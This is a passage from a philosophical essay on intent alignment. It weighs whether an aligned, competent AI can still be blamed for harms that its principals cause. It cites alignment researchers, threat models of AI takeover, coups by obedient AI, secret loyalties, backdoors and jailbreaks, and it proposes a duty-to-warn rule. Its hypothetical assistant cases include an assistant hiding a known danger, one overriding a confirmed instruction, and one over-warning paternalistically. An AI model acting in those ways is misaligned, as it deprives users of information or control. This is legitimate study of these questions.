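In 2024 the alignment researcher Seth Herd openly accepted a drawback of this kind. He distinguished value alignment, where an AI's own values are close enough to humanity's, from "personal intent alignment", where the AI follows the instructions or short-term wishes of particular people. He thought value alignment was better but probably harder to achieve, and favoured personal intent alignment as a first stage. In his view, its main advantage is that developers don't have to get everything right at the first attempt. They can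 ask the AI to explain its goals, tell it to check that it has understood an order before acting, and shut it down to correct it. They might eventually use its help to achieve value alignment. He expected the people in charge of AI projects to choose this course anyway, since they would prefer an AI that follows their own orders.

Herd wanted AIs to defer to people because an AI that follows instructions is easier to correct. This reason has little to do with consent or professional roles. It holds whether or not the person giving the instructions has a right to what they ask for, so it still applies in variant (d), where the argument from authority fails. But Herd did not use this reason to excuse the resulting harm. He called it a "huge downside" that fallible, selfish humans would control systems with immense destructive potential, and he named conflict and ill use as the dangers. He thought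 that a world with many such AIs, each able to improve itself, would be highly dangerous, though not certain to end in disaster. His position shows that someone can favour building intent-aligned AI without adopting the source version, by counting in full the harms that principals cause and judging that the first stage is still worth the risk.

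## The case that the narrower claim says too little

Unlike Herd, defenders of the source version leave out the harms that principals cause. Critics raise two objections to this. The first is that the claim becomes empty, meaning that it is true whatever AIs do. The second is that it becomes irrelevant, because even a correct and informative statement about AIs might be of little use to people who want to know whether AI will go well.

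### Changing a definition to save a claim

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote *Proofs and Refutations*, which first appeared as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964, as a dialogue in an imaginary classroom. The students are discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, Euler's conjecture is that

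V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners (V), 12 edges (E) and 6 faces (F), so V − E + F = 2. In a classroom dialogue by Lakatos, one student brings up a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Another student replies that it is a monster, not a polyhedron, and offers a definition that excludes it. When more counterexamples follow, he tightens the definition again. Lakatos called this "monster-barring". A classmate mockingly suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2.

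Antony Flew, another philosopher, described an everyday version in *Thinking About Thinking* (1975). A Scotsman reads in his newspaper about a sex offender in Brighton and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a worse offender in Aberdeen, and he responds that no *true* Scotsman would do that. The Aberdeen case refuted his original claim, which was about the people of Scotland. No case could refute the new claim, because he will deny that any offender is a true Scotsman, but it no longer tells us anything about how Scots behave.

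Narrowing a claim can be legitimate, though. In Lakatos's dialogue, the teacher's proof of the conjecture begins by removing one face of the solid, imagining that the rest is made of rubber, and stretching it flat. The proof fails for the hollow cube at this step because removing a face from the outer surface leaves the inner one closed. A student who notices this can restrict the theorem to solids that stretch flat once a face is removed. This condition excludes the hollow cube, as the monster-barrer's definition did, but it comes from the proof, and we can check whether a new solid meets it without counting corners.

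This suggests testing a narrowed claim about AI by asking someone with no stake in the debate about a case nobody has discussed. Without knowing how the case turned out, they have to say whether it would count against the claim if harm followed. If they can answer, the defender has legitimately changed the claim's scope, but if they first have to ask which answer the defender would like, the defender has retreated. The defender must also give up whatever they had concluded from the wider claim. For example, someone who argued that intent alignment deserves most of the research money because it would make AI go well needs a new argument about the money if they now claim only that the AI will not be the source of harm.

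Christiano, Hubinger and Shah never promised good outcomes unconditionally, so they had no wider claim to give up. Clifton and colleagues' study of unendorsed conflict comes close to passing the blind test because they fixed the criterion before looking for failures, although the phrase "on reflection" leaves some cases open. But a defender of the narrower claim who hears about Mara's tax penalty and answers only that it was her own doing hasn't yet passed either part of the test.

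### When the claim cannot be false

The charge of emptiness depends on what "source" means. Let A stand for "the AI was aligned", C for "the AI was competent" and S for "the AI was the source of the harm". The source version is then:

(A ∧ C) → ¬S

where ¬ means "not". Suppose a defender explains that an AI is the source of a harm only when the harm happened because the AI was misaligned or incompetent. This gives us:

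S → (¬A ∨ ¬C)

The second formula restates the first. If being the source requires a defect in aims or abilities, an AI with no such defect can't be the source. We can know this without observing any AI, and it would still be true if obedient AIs had helped a dictator starve half the population.

The defender can avoid this by defining "source" without mentioning alignment or competence. For example, an AI might be the source of any harm that would not have happened without its action. This gives the claim content, but variant (a) may refute it. If Mara would never have deleted the folder herself, then by this definition her aligned and competent assistant was the source of a 20,000-euro loss. Other definitions would not count the assistant as the source in that case, but they have problems in other cases. The source version may still be true, but a defender can't treat it as certain by definition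 and also offer it as reassurance about real AIs.

Hubinger's implication comes close to the same problem. In an earlier wording of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, he called an agent intent aligned if its objective was "outer aligned", and called an objective outer aligned if the models that performed optimally on it were intent aligned. A commenter pointed out that the definitions were circular. Hubinger agreed and rewrote the first one to refer to optimal policies instead.

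Another commenter asked how well an agent has to pursue its objective before we judge whether the objective is acceptable. A weak robot trying to beat you at chess just makes good chess moves, but a stronger robot with the same objective might work out how to drug your tea. If "aligned" means that the robot behaves acceptably at its present level of ability, then making an aligned robot more competent could make it dangerous, and the sufficiency claim is false. If "aligned" means that the robot would behave acceptably however powerfully it pursued its objective, then the weak robot was never aligned, even though it has only played chess. Hubinger's final wording is much nearer to the second reading. This protects the sufficiency claim but makes it hard to use, because an evaluator can't tell from watching the weak robot play chess what it would do if it were more capable.

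"Competence" can protect the claim in a similar way. A defender can say that the well-meaning researcher in the review of Hubinger's post lacks capability robustness because she has done very badly at her own objective. She wants people to flourish but has built a machine that harms them. This explanation isn't circular, because it compares the result with her aims rather than with our opinion of her conduct.

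However, she may have passed every ordinary test of ability before the machine did its damage. Her earlier systems worked, say, and her colleagues trusted her judgement. Someone applying the blind test the day before she switched the machine on would then have called her competent. If the disaster is the only evidence that she was incompetent, "competent" has come to mean "has not caused a disaster". Every counterexample then becomes proof that its agent was incompetent, so none can count against the claim.

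A defender can also move failures between the two conditions. In the debate that followed Christiano's post, one participant asked about a system that learns a user's goals by inverse reinforcement learning. If the system makes poor assumptions about how humans behave, it may infer entirely the wrong goals. The participant saw no clear line between trying to do what the user wants but being mistaken and pursuing something unrelated. A commenter on Hubinger's post, writing for the *Alignment Newsletter*, had a related doubt about Hubinger's terms. The commenter expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power and data, and expected no clear divide between a system keeping its skills in new conditions and keeping its goals.

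The more modest of two replies is that even a tautology can help people organise their work. If every harm that counts as the AI's comes from its aims or its abilities, researchers know to look at those two things, and Hubinger offered his diagram for that sort of purpose.

The other reply is to fix a standard of competence in advance. Suppose an assistant counts as competent with files if it makes no more serious errors than a careful bookkeeper over 10,000 varied trial tasks. Some assistants that pass will still ruin somebody's accounts through a blunder of their own, so the claim that a competent, aligned AI is *never* the source of harm will turn out to be false. The defender can then say that such harms will be rare, or

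P(S | A ∧ C) ≤ ε

where ε is some small number that the defender has to name. This is no longer a guarantee, and somebody would have to measure the rate. But it is a claim about AIs rather than about words, and it seems to be the best available answer to the charge of emptiness.

### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

Even if a defender has done all this, and the source version is now definite and true, it may offer little reassurance. A bank might truthfully promise that its vault opens only to someone with the right key, but that would not much reassure a depositor who knew that burglars had copied the key.

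John Nay makes a complaint of this kind in *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*. Part of his case is that different people's intentions conflict, but he also thinks it matters which problem we solve first. He wants "societal alignment", in which AIs take their values from democratic processes, for example by learning from legislation and court opinions. If researchers achieve intent alignment first, people with obedient AGIs will suddenly have much more power than others, and their advantage is likely to grow. They will then have a reason to obstruct societal alignment, because it would require them to give up some of that power. Nay concludes that solving intent alignment first could increase the risk of existential catastrophe.

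One commenter replied that sufficiently strong intent alignment implies societal alignment, because everything we ask for carries an unspoken condition that the AI not disrupt social order. Someone who asks an AI to clone a strawberry also wants to stay healthy and wants traffic to keep moving while the AI works. Another commenter answered that many people want to disrupt social order, or want other things that are bad for other people.

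The reply is right about most requests. When Mara tells the AI to delete a folder, she surely also means "and don't destroy anything I need". The reply fails when the principal wants to harm others, or is happy to accept harm to them as a result of the request. To defend it in those cases, someone would have to claim that a person plotting to overthrow a government doesn't really want to overthrow it.

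Other commenters thought that the outcome would depend on who had the AI. One suggested that an intent-aligned AGI could help a thoughtful, altruistic team reach moral conclusions much sooner than they otherwise would. Another preferred to distribute AI so widely that nobody could dominate. Nay noted that these hopes were far apart, and guessed that reality would fall somewhere between them. Either might work, but each requires a condition about who has the AI, in addition to intent alignment.

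The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that intent-aligned AGI would itself create catastrophic risks, mainly by concentrating power in its operators. They might use the AGI as a weapon, or to set up a dictatorship that neither rebels nor foreign armies could remove. A dictator might also hand over so much authority to the AI that it ended up in control. Friederich called the individual scenarios extremely speculative, but his main claim was that some lasting catastrophe of this kind will probably happen eventually. His reason was that even if the first operators are benevolent, power may corrupt them or others may replace them.

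He borrowed a distinction from Bostrom to explain why time matters. Misaligned AGI mostly creates a *transition risk*, which may be very high at first but falls to nearly zero once people know how to build aligned systems and do so. Aligned AGI creates a *state risk*, which continues for as long as the technology exists. If the chance of catastrophic abuse is p each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

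1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, an invented figure, this comes to about 63 per cent over a century.

Friederich's conclusion depends on the yearly chance in the formula staying roughly constant, or at least not shrinking quickly, and a defender can dispute that. If better institutions halved the yearly chance every ten years, the total would level off at about 18 per cent, however long we waited. Friederich gave a reason to expect the danger to persist. Even if only elected leaders may use the AGI, and only under strict rules, an AI that tries to do what its operator wants will not resist a leader who ignores those rules. He compared it to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the law.

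Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop the historical basis for Friederich's worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. A leader with enough loyal AIs would need far fewer soldiers and officials. Davidson and his coauthors propose, among other measures, that developers set rules against AIs assisting with coups.

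The report also discusses AIs with secret loyalties, which pose a problem for the source version. A ministry might use an AI that the developer's chief executive has secretly made loyal to himself. The AI is misaligned if the ministry is the principal, but perfectly aligned if the chief executive is. A defender of the source version who waits until after a coup to pick the principal can therefore call the AI either aligned or misaligned.

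Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, present misalignment and misuse as a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal it could have. An aligned AGI might let some humans disempower the rest. This kind of misuse seems to depend on alignment, since operators can't use an AGI to set up a dictatorship if they can't control it. On this argument, the source version does more than overlook misuse, because an AI that meets its conditions is the kind a would-be dictator needs.

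Suppose, for illustration, that alignment work cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20 per cent to 2 per cent but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. If we treat the two as mutually exclusive, the total risk falls from 21 per cent to 10 per cent, an improvement of 11 percentage points. Counting only harms that come from the AI, as the source version does, gives an improvement of 18 points. The work is still well worth doing in this example, but with other numbers it might not be, and the source version would not show this.

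Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat the dilemma as a trade-off that varies with context and needs empirical study. They don't think it is inescapable, and they argue that there could in principle be alignment methods that don't increase the risk of misuse. But they think many present methods plausibly do increase it. They recommend other measures alongside alignment, including good governance and methods for controlling AIs.

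A defender can build on the concession about methods by pointing out that developers can train an AI to refuse dangerous requests, so that a terrorist gains little from its skill. But an AI that refuses is not doing what its user wants, so it counts as intent aligned only if the developer is the principal. Such training protects the public from users, but not from the developer or a government that has taken control of it, if either has bad intentions.

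### Problems that drop out of sight

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about alignment for many years, objected to the terminology's effect on researchers, whereas the critics above objected to what obedient AI would let people do. He agreed with Shah that dividing the task into motivation and competence could help break up a large problem. But he worried that it moves some problems he considered crucial and urgent out of "AI alignment" and into "competence", implying that they matter less. His examples were helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He didn't think the line between motivation and competence matched the line between urgent and less urgent problems. Even using "AI alignment" in Christiano's sense made him feel that he was implicitly agreeing with Christiano's priorities.

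The forum post *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* proposes separate words for two things that "alignment" can mean. "Aimability" means getting AI systems to do what their creator or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" means choosing goals that we ultimately think lead to the best outcomes. The post says that people can't agree which of the two "alignment" refers to, while in practice almost all the technical work is on aimability. If so, the narrower claim, that the AI is not the source of harm, could make this imbalance look more reasonable than it is, because a field that promises only that AIs will do what people intend has no obvious reason to fund research on which goals to choose.

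Christiano defended his usage by saying that researchers need *some* term for this problem, to distinguish it from problems such as understanding what humans want or "solving philosophy". That seems fair, since a hospital can have a cardiology department without suggesting that kidneys are unimportant. Whether people conclude that the other problems matter less depends on who controls the budget, and Dai did not measure how often they do.

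A more substantial reply in the debate was that a well-motivated AI would help with the neglected problems. On this view, it should be easy to get such an AI to realise that it ought to help us understand our values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until we do. The answer was that realising this may be easy, but helping seems much harder. It is also unclear how the AI could tell which actions are irreversible before it knows what we value. No action can be undone in every respect, so "reversible" has to mean that we can restore the things we care about. If Mara's assistant restored her deleted accounts from a backup a month later, she would have every file back but might have missed the tax deadline. An assistant that knew only about files would classify the deletion as reversible.

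Shah imagined an opponent raising a similar objection, that intent alignment might cut the risk from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, while a more ambitious programme would cut it to 1 per cent (the figures were only illustrative). He replied that researchers could turn to the remaining risk once intent alignment had achieved the first reduction. This is persuasive if the remaining problems can safely be left until later. But if AIs were already manipulating people's values by then, the manipulation would have impaired the judgement of the people setting the new priorities.

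### Who is in charge may not matter

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo suggested that people should stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment. While AIs are tools, it is fairly clear whether a human is using one to do harm. Once they are agents, misusing an AI will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself, and it will then behave much like an AI that chose the same goal for itself. The two cases differ only in "the very first bit", where the goal came from, and Ngo doubted that this was the right way to classify the dangers.

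He argued that much of the technical work is the same too:

| Concern about misalignment | Similar concern about misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitoring what the AI does | Monitoring what users do with the AI |
| An AI that behaves well until it switches to a different plan | An AI with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change its behaviour |
| AIs that pass each other hidden messages which lead to bad behaviour | Humans who "jailbreak" an AI with inputs that get past its safeguards |
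| An AI that seizes power | People who use AI to concentrate power |

He also thought the distinction misleads people about policy, because the size of the actor can matter more than whether it is human. States have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and they will have advanced AI whether or not anyone releases it, so someone who worries mainly about states may want open models for defence. Many people instead think of AI-assisted bioweapons as a danger from terrorists, which is a reason not to release powerful models openly.

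Ngo proposed replacing both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. The humans might be in charge, or the AIs might be, or nobody might know which. He said that for most purposes we don't need to find out.

If Ngo is right, the source version depends entirely on something he would ignore, which is whether a person told the AI to act. Under that version, an AI that seized a country's power stations on a general's orders would not count as the source of the harm, but one that did the same thing unprompted would. The difference would matter little to the people left without electricity, and the engineers trying to stop the attack might not be able to detect it.

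A defender can answer that where an attack begins still matters for preventing it, which is why DeepMind groups risks by remedy. Arresting the general stops one attack but not the other. Ngo's definition also depends heavily on the word "illegitimate", which he had no time to explain in a talk of a few minutes. People on opposite sides of a coup usually disagree about which side is legitimate, so applying his category still requires hard judgements about humans. The category also leaves out most harm caused by principals. Mara lost her accounts even though neither she nor her assistant was trying to grab power. Ngo's argument is strongest for large, deliberate attacks, where the source version offers the least protection.

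### Losing influence without a takeover

Some critics describe a catastrophe that no one sets out to cause. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control of their future through small improvements in AI, without any coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power. States have needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed workers, so both have had reasons to pay some attention to what ordinary people want. As AIs take over the work, those reasons weaken. Culture may also become less responsive to what people want if AIs come to produce much of it.

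Intent alignment doesn't obviously prevent AI from leaving people worse off. Suppose ten firms compete in a town, and each asks its AI how to cut costs. Each AI correctly advises replacing most of the staff, and each owner agrees, because a firm that held back would lose its customers to the other nine. Most people in the town lose their wages, along with the influence they had because their work was needed. Yet every AI has done what its principal wanted and done it well, and on many definitions none of them is the source of the harm.

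Christiano's work suggests a reply. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes us much better at getting what we can measure, and he listed it among the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". An AI that merely maximises measured profit will keep doing so while the town declines, but one that is trying to do what the owner wants might tell her that she is about to impoverish her neighbours and ask whether she minds.

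This seems right where the trouble comes from pursuing a poor measure of what people want. It is less convincing where the trouble comes from competition. The owner may mind very much and still go ahead, because stopping alone would only close her firm. Aligned AIs might help all ten owners negotiate an agreement, but only if the owners wanted one. Even then, people outside the town could undercut it.

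### A necessary condition need not be sufficient

The defender's most general reply is that critics who call the narrower claim irrelevant expect too much of it. Working brakes don't guarantee a safe journey, since the driver may be drunk or the bridge may be out, but brakes still matter for safety. The critics have shown that AI may not go well even if it isn't the source of a catastrophe. The defender can agree, and claim only that AI can't go well if it is the source of one.

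An exchange under Nay's post supports this reply. A commenter explained that some researchers focus on intent alignment because they fear that a powerful AI built by present methods could not faithfully pursue *any* goal without seeking power. Nay answered that this problem would affect societal alignment just as much. That answer helps the defender, because if we can't get an AI to pursue a goal we choose for it, we can't get it to pursue society's goals either.

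The reply shows only that we need AIs that don't cause catastrophes, and intent alignment may be just one way to get them. Friederich denied that AIs must always try to do what their operators want. He proposed AGI that belongs to society across generations and resists capture by any individual, partly modeled on a constitutional court. Building it would presumably still require control over its goals. He allowed that people who use "alignment" in a broader sense might call such an AGI aligned, but it would not be intent aligned with its operators in Christiano's sense.

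The comparison with brakes also fails because making a powerful AI obedient may make it especially attractive to people who would misuse it and may give its owner power over others, while fitting brakes to a car does neither. Intent alignment can be necessary for a good outcome and still be dangerous to achieve before the other necessary conditions are met, so a developer who is close to achieving it has to ask who will be giving the AI its orders.

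## A middle view: harms a faithful assistant should have helped prevent

A general who orders an AI to seize a country's power stations knows what he is asking for. In variant (b), Mara doesn't realise the folder holds her only accounts, and her assistant knows but says nothing. A defender of the source version can answer in both cases that a person gave the order, but this answer is weaker in Mara's case because a good human assistant would have told her.

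This suggests a position between the outcome version and the source version. On this middle view, whether a harm caused by the principal counts against the AI depends on what a faithful agent owes the person it acts for. Lawyers have worked out in some detail what human agents owe, so the view can start from their answer.

### What an agent owes its principal

The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers, company managers and estate agents. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, practising lawyers and academics, summarised the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Courts don't have to follow a restatement, but they often do. Three of its duties bear on Mara's case:

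- **Care** (section 8.08). An agent must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. An agent who claims special skills must meet the standard of agents who have them.
- **Instructions** (section 8.09). An agent must stay within the authority that the principal has given and must follow the principal's lawful instructions.
- **Information** (section 8.11). An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or if they matter to the agent's duties. The agent need not do so if it would breach a superior duty to someone else.

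Suppose a woman tells her estate agent to accept an offer of 300,000 euros for her house, and the agent knows that another buyer is about to offer 320,000. The agent must tell her. If she still prefers the first buyer, perhaps because she likes the family, the agent must accept the lower offer. The agent would break the duty to inform by accepting it without telling her about the other buyer, and the duty to follow instructions by holding out for the extra 20,000 against her wishes.

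These duties bind people and companies, not software, so for Mara's assistant they are only a model of faithful service. They are still useful because they cover what an agent should do when it knows more than its principal, which the definitions of intent alignment leave vague.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix 2026) gives a reason to think that an agent with exactly its principal's aims may still need a separate duty to inform her. The paper applies the economist's account of principals and agents to AI. In the idealised economic model, a principal who has the same information as her agent can write a contract that makes the agent serve her, even if their goals differ. If their information differs, the agent may inadvertently do something she doesn't want, even if their incentives are identical. LaCroix concludes that conflicting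 incentives between humans are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal–agent problem. Christiano also described alignment in terms of principals and agents, but he was concerned with differences in aims. Mara's assistant in (b) may have no aims but hers, and she still loses her accounts because it had information that she lacked.

Nyrup (2026) points out in *Travis LaCroix, Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's book, that the comparison with human agents has limits. Human agents usually know more than their principals about their own conduct and abilities, but an AI system may have no access to such information about itself, or may be unable to use it as a person would. Mara's assistant can look inside a folder and report what it finds, but it may not be able to tell her that it tends to confuse folders with similar names. Its developer is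 better placed to discover that, so the developer should probably have the duty to warn her about the assistant's weaknesses.

### The rule

Together, the duties suggest a rule for AI. A harm that follows from a principal's instruction counts against the AI if, when the AI acts:

1. the AI knows of the harm or should know of it,
2. the principal does not know of it, and
3. a warning is possible.

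The words "should know" come from the duty to inform. Without them, an AI could avoid all blame by never looking inside a folder. The second condition limits the duty to cases where there is something to tell. The third excuses an AI that has to act at once and can't reach anyone, though an assistant told to delete a folder can nearly always wait.

An outsider could check these conditions from the assistant's records on the day of the deletion, before the tax office had fined anyone, so the rule does fairly well on the blind test for narrowed claims. Its weak point is "should know", because almost any harm looks foreseeable afterwards. One way to set the standard in advance is to ask whether a check that took little effort relative to the stakes would have revealed the danger. An assistant can search Mara's disk for a second copy of her accounts in seconds, so if it deletes the folder without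 searching, it should have known of the danger.

This standard may be much more demanding for an AI than for a person. A human bookkeeper couldn't reread ten years of letters from the tax office before deleting a folder, but an AI perhaps could. The standard also depends on which agents we compare the AI with. If developers only ever sold assistants that delete without checking, all of them, including Mara's, would be excused when compared with each other but not when compared with a careful human bookkeeper.

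An AI can fail this test and still be aligned in Christiano's sense, since he expects an aligned AI to sometimes misjudge when to ask. Someone who combines the rule with the sufficiency claim therefore has to treat giving proper warnings as part of competence, which makes the claim more demanding. An assistant that deleted exactly the right files in 10,000 trials but never mentioned what was in them would pass an ordinary test of file handling and fail this one.

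### Applying the rule to Mara

| Variant | What the assistant knew | What Mara knew | Does the loss count against the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It warned her and she confirmed | That this was the only copy | The same, from the warning | No |
| (b) It knew and said nothing | That this was the only copy | Only that she wanted the folder gone | Yes |
| (c) It suggested the deletion | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if a cheap check would have shown the danger and nobody told her |
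| (d) The partner pays | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if the assistant should have warned Mara; otherwise the rule doesn't settle it |

The duty-based rule gives its clearest answer in variant (b). Christiano's definition made the answer depend on why the assistant kept quiet, and DeepMind's made it depend on what the developer wanted, but neither matters under this rule. Mara could change the result, though, because a principal can tell an agent what she doesn't want to hear. If she had told the assistant never to trouble her about deletions, its silence might count as obedience, depending on what she meant. If she was only tired of questions about duplicate photographs, she hadn't obviously agreed to lose her accounts without notice.

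In variant (a), the assistant warned Mara about the copy but not about the penalty. That warning is enough for most business owners, because they know they need their accounts at tax time. But if Mara had just opened her first business, and the assistant could see that a tax inspection was due in a month, it should have mentioned the inspection too. The rule is about whether she knew of the harm, and knowing one fact that leads to it may not be enough.

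In variant (c), the assistant should take more care because the deletion was its own suggestion. It can't assume that Mara has already thought about it, as it might if it were carrying out her order, so it should have checked the folder first. But suppose it did check, told her everything it found, and still recommended the deletion to free some disk space. Mara agreed, though she would never have thought of it alone. Under the rule, the assistant is then not responsible, because Mara had all the facts. People who think it is still responsible for suggesting the deletion need some other principle.

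The verdict on variant (d) depends on what Mara knew. If she had no idea that her business partner would have to pay, she would surely have wanted to know, so the assistant failed *her* by staying silent. If she knew and went ahead, the assistant had nothing to tell her. Her partner still loses 20,000 euros, and he has no claim under a rule about what agents owe their principals.

### Where two developers draw the line

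AI companies have to decide such questions when they train their models. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a general statement of the company's approach, defines misalignment as behaviour "not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". Its examples include an AI whose actions on behalf of its user have unintended bad consequences, and an AI that influences people to do things they otherwise wouldn't.

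This definition is hard to reconcile with the source version, because a harm can be the AI's failure even though it acted for a user and a person took the final step. It is also wider than the duty-based rule in two ways. First, it has no condition about what the AI could have known. Suppose a second copy of Mara's accounts existed when the assistant checked, and the drive holding it failed a minute after the deletion. Read literally, the definition counts this as misalignment because the bad consequence was unintended, whereas the duty-based rule excuses the assistant. Second, the definition covers variant (c) even when the assistant disclosed everything, because Mara acted on the assistant's influence. Taken literally, though, it would also cover good advice, since an assistant that persuades Mara to back up her files has influenced her to do something she otherwise wouldn't have done.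 OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to call that a failure, but the definition gives no way to separate the two cases.

The definition also lists several standards that can conflict. Deleting the folder followed Mara's instruction but went against her goal of running a solvent business.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives more detailed guidance. It separates three kinds of risk. An assistant may pursue the wrong objective, as when a user asks it to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files. It may understand the task but carry it out badly. Or it may cause harm simply by following a user's or developer's instructions. OpenAI wants models to obey except where specific rules require them to refuse or to give only a safe, partial answer.

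OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may "politely push back" against a request that seems to run counter to the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. This closely matches the agency-law sequence of informing and then obeying, and it fits variant (a). OpenAI also asks the assistant to prefer methods it can undo and to back things up before taking irreversible steps. In one example, a user asks an assistant to delete six months of promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead. An assistant that followed this advice in variant (b) would have moved Mara's folder somewhere safe, and she might have avoided the penalty even if neither of them had thought about tax.

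OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date these rules on side effects to September 2025, along with a rule that assistants must act within an agreed scope. OpenAI's models were then moving beyond chat into tasks that involve taking actions. The company has revised the Model Spec since October 2025, and described its December 2025 and August 2026 updates as mainly about teenage users, false premises in requests, and clarity about what models can and can't do.

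The Model Spec also contains language close to the source version. It says a model should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting but may tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could ask the same question. OpenAI considers this an issue of "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". It applies this reasoning to information with an ordinary legitimate use, but not to everything users request. A model that explained how to build a bomb would be misbehaving even if a user had asked, because it would break a rule that no user can override.

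The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, takes a similar view of warnings. If Claude is fixing one bug in a program and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If Claude thinks the user's preferred way of fixing the bug is wrong, it can voice its concerns and should then try to do it the user's way. Anthropic bases this on the user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". Mara's own files in variant (a) are within her purview, but her partner's 20,000 euros in variant (d) are not, or at least not obviously.

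Anthropic compares Claude to an employee who acts on an employer's reasonable instructions without asking for reasons, unless the instructions involve a serious ethical violation, such as illegality or serious harm to others. The more harmful an instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give a business that uses it. An order is therefore a partial excuse that weakens as the possible harm grows. Under the duty-based rule, by contrast, an order excuses the AI only if the person who gave it knew what would follow.

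Both companies restrict what a model may do on its own initiative, even for good reasons. OpenAI forbids an assistant to go beyond the agreed scope of a task without approval, including when this seems best for the user, and it doesn't want models to act as enforcers of law or morality. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid assuming too much about what users "really" want. An assistant that secretly kept Mara's folder after she had confirmed the deletion would be hard to defend under either document.

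Anthropic says that it is ultimately responsible for Claude, and that businesses which build on Claude accept responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms. So when a harm doesn't count against the AI, the user needn't bear all the responsibility for it. Both documents show that leading developers intend their models to warn people and refuse some orders, but they are not evidence of how reliably the models do so. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

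### Warnings and paternalism

A duty to warn can turn into a habit of interfering. There is always another fact Mara might like to know, and always some chance that she hasn't fully understood the last one. If an assistant is blamed for silence but never for interfering, it has a reason to warn her about everything, then ask whether she is sure, then suggest that she wait a day before deciding. By then it has taken over much of a decision that was supposed to be hers.

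Part of the answer is that the duty to inform ends when the principal has the facts. From then on the agent must follow her lawful instructions, and an agent who keeps arguing is no longer doing its job. If Mara confirms the deletion half a second after the warning appears, the assistant may reasonably suspect that she hasn't read it and ask once more in plainer words. Feinberg's soft paternalism allows this brief interference. If she then says that she has read the warning and wants the folder gone, only hard paternalism would justify refusing.

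Frequent warnings can also protect people less than occasional ones. Suppose that Mara's assistant deletes 2,000 items a year for her, and that four of these deletions would destroy something she needs. If it warns her every time, she soon clicks without reading and takes in only one warning in ten, so on average she saves 0.4 of the four items. If it instead warns her only about 50 deletions that a quick check has marked as risky, including three of the four dangerous ones, and she reads nine in ten of these warnings, she saves 2.7 items on average. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI also worries that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically. An assistant that makes a reasonable effort to inform someone will therefore leave most things out.

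Developers can also count needless warnings as failures. Anthropic tells Claude that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. In one Model Spec example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI marks a reply as wrong if it insists on addressing the ethics first.

These replies don't give an exact stopping point. Anthropic also asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing, which could justify a lot of unrequested advice, and it calls the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one". The duty-based rule is narrower because it concerns facts the principal lacks, not whether her choices are good for her. But an assistant can also use facts to steer people. It could describe a one-in-a-thousand risk so vividly that Mara gives up a sensible plan, without telling her anything false.

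### Duties to other people

Variant (d) raises a different problem. Counting the partner's loss against the assistant when Mara knew about it and went ahead assumes that the assistant owed the partner something. But if an AI has duties to people other than its principal, and those duties can override its orders, then its principal's intent is no longer the standard we judge it by. A defender of intent alignment may say that this is a different theory.

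Part of the reply is that the conflict arises less often than it seems. Most people would want to know that an order is about to cost their business partner 20,000 euros, so the duty to inform Mara also protects her partner. He needs separate protection only when she knows about the loss and doesn't care.

For those cases, agency law already limits what agents may do, whatever the principal wants. Agents have a duty to follow only lawful instructions, and a superior duty to someone else can restrict what they tell their principals. An accountant who refuses to forge a client's invoices still works for that client, and an AI could likewise serve its principal's intent within limits that other people have set. This partly concedes the objection, because the middle view then requires more than intent alignment with the user.

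How much more an assistant should do to prevent harm depends on who sets its limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one "we want our models to pursue autonomously". Its models are supposed to follow a ranked set of instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people would object to a particular result. OpenAI argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. It prefers a few fixed prohibitions, mainly against catastrophic or physical harm and breaking the law, and leaves most other decisions to users and developers.

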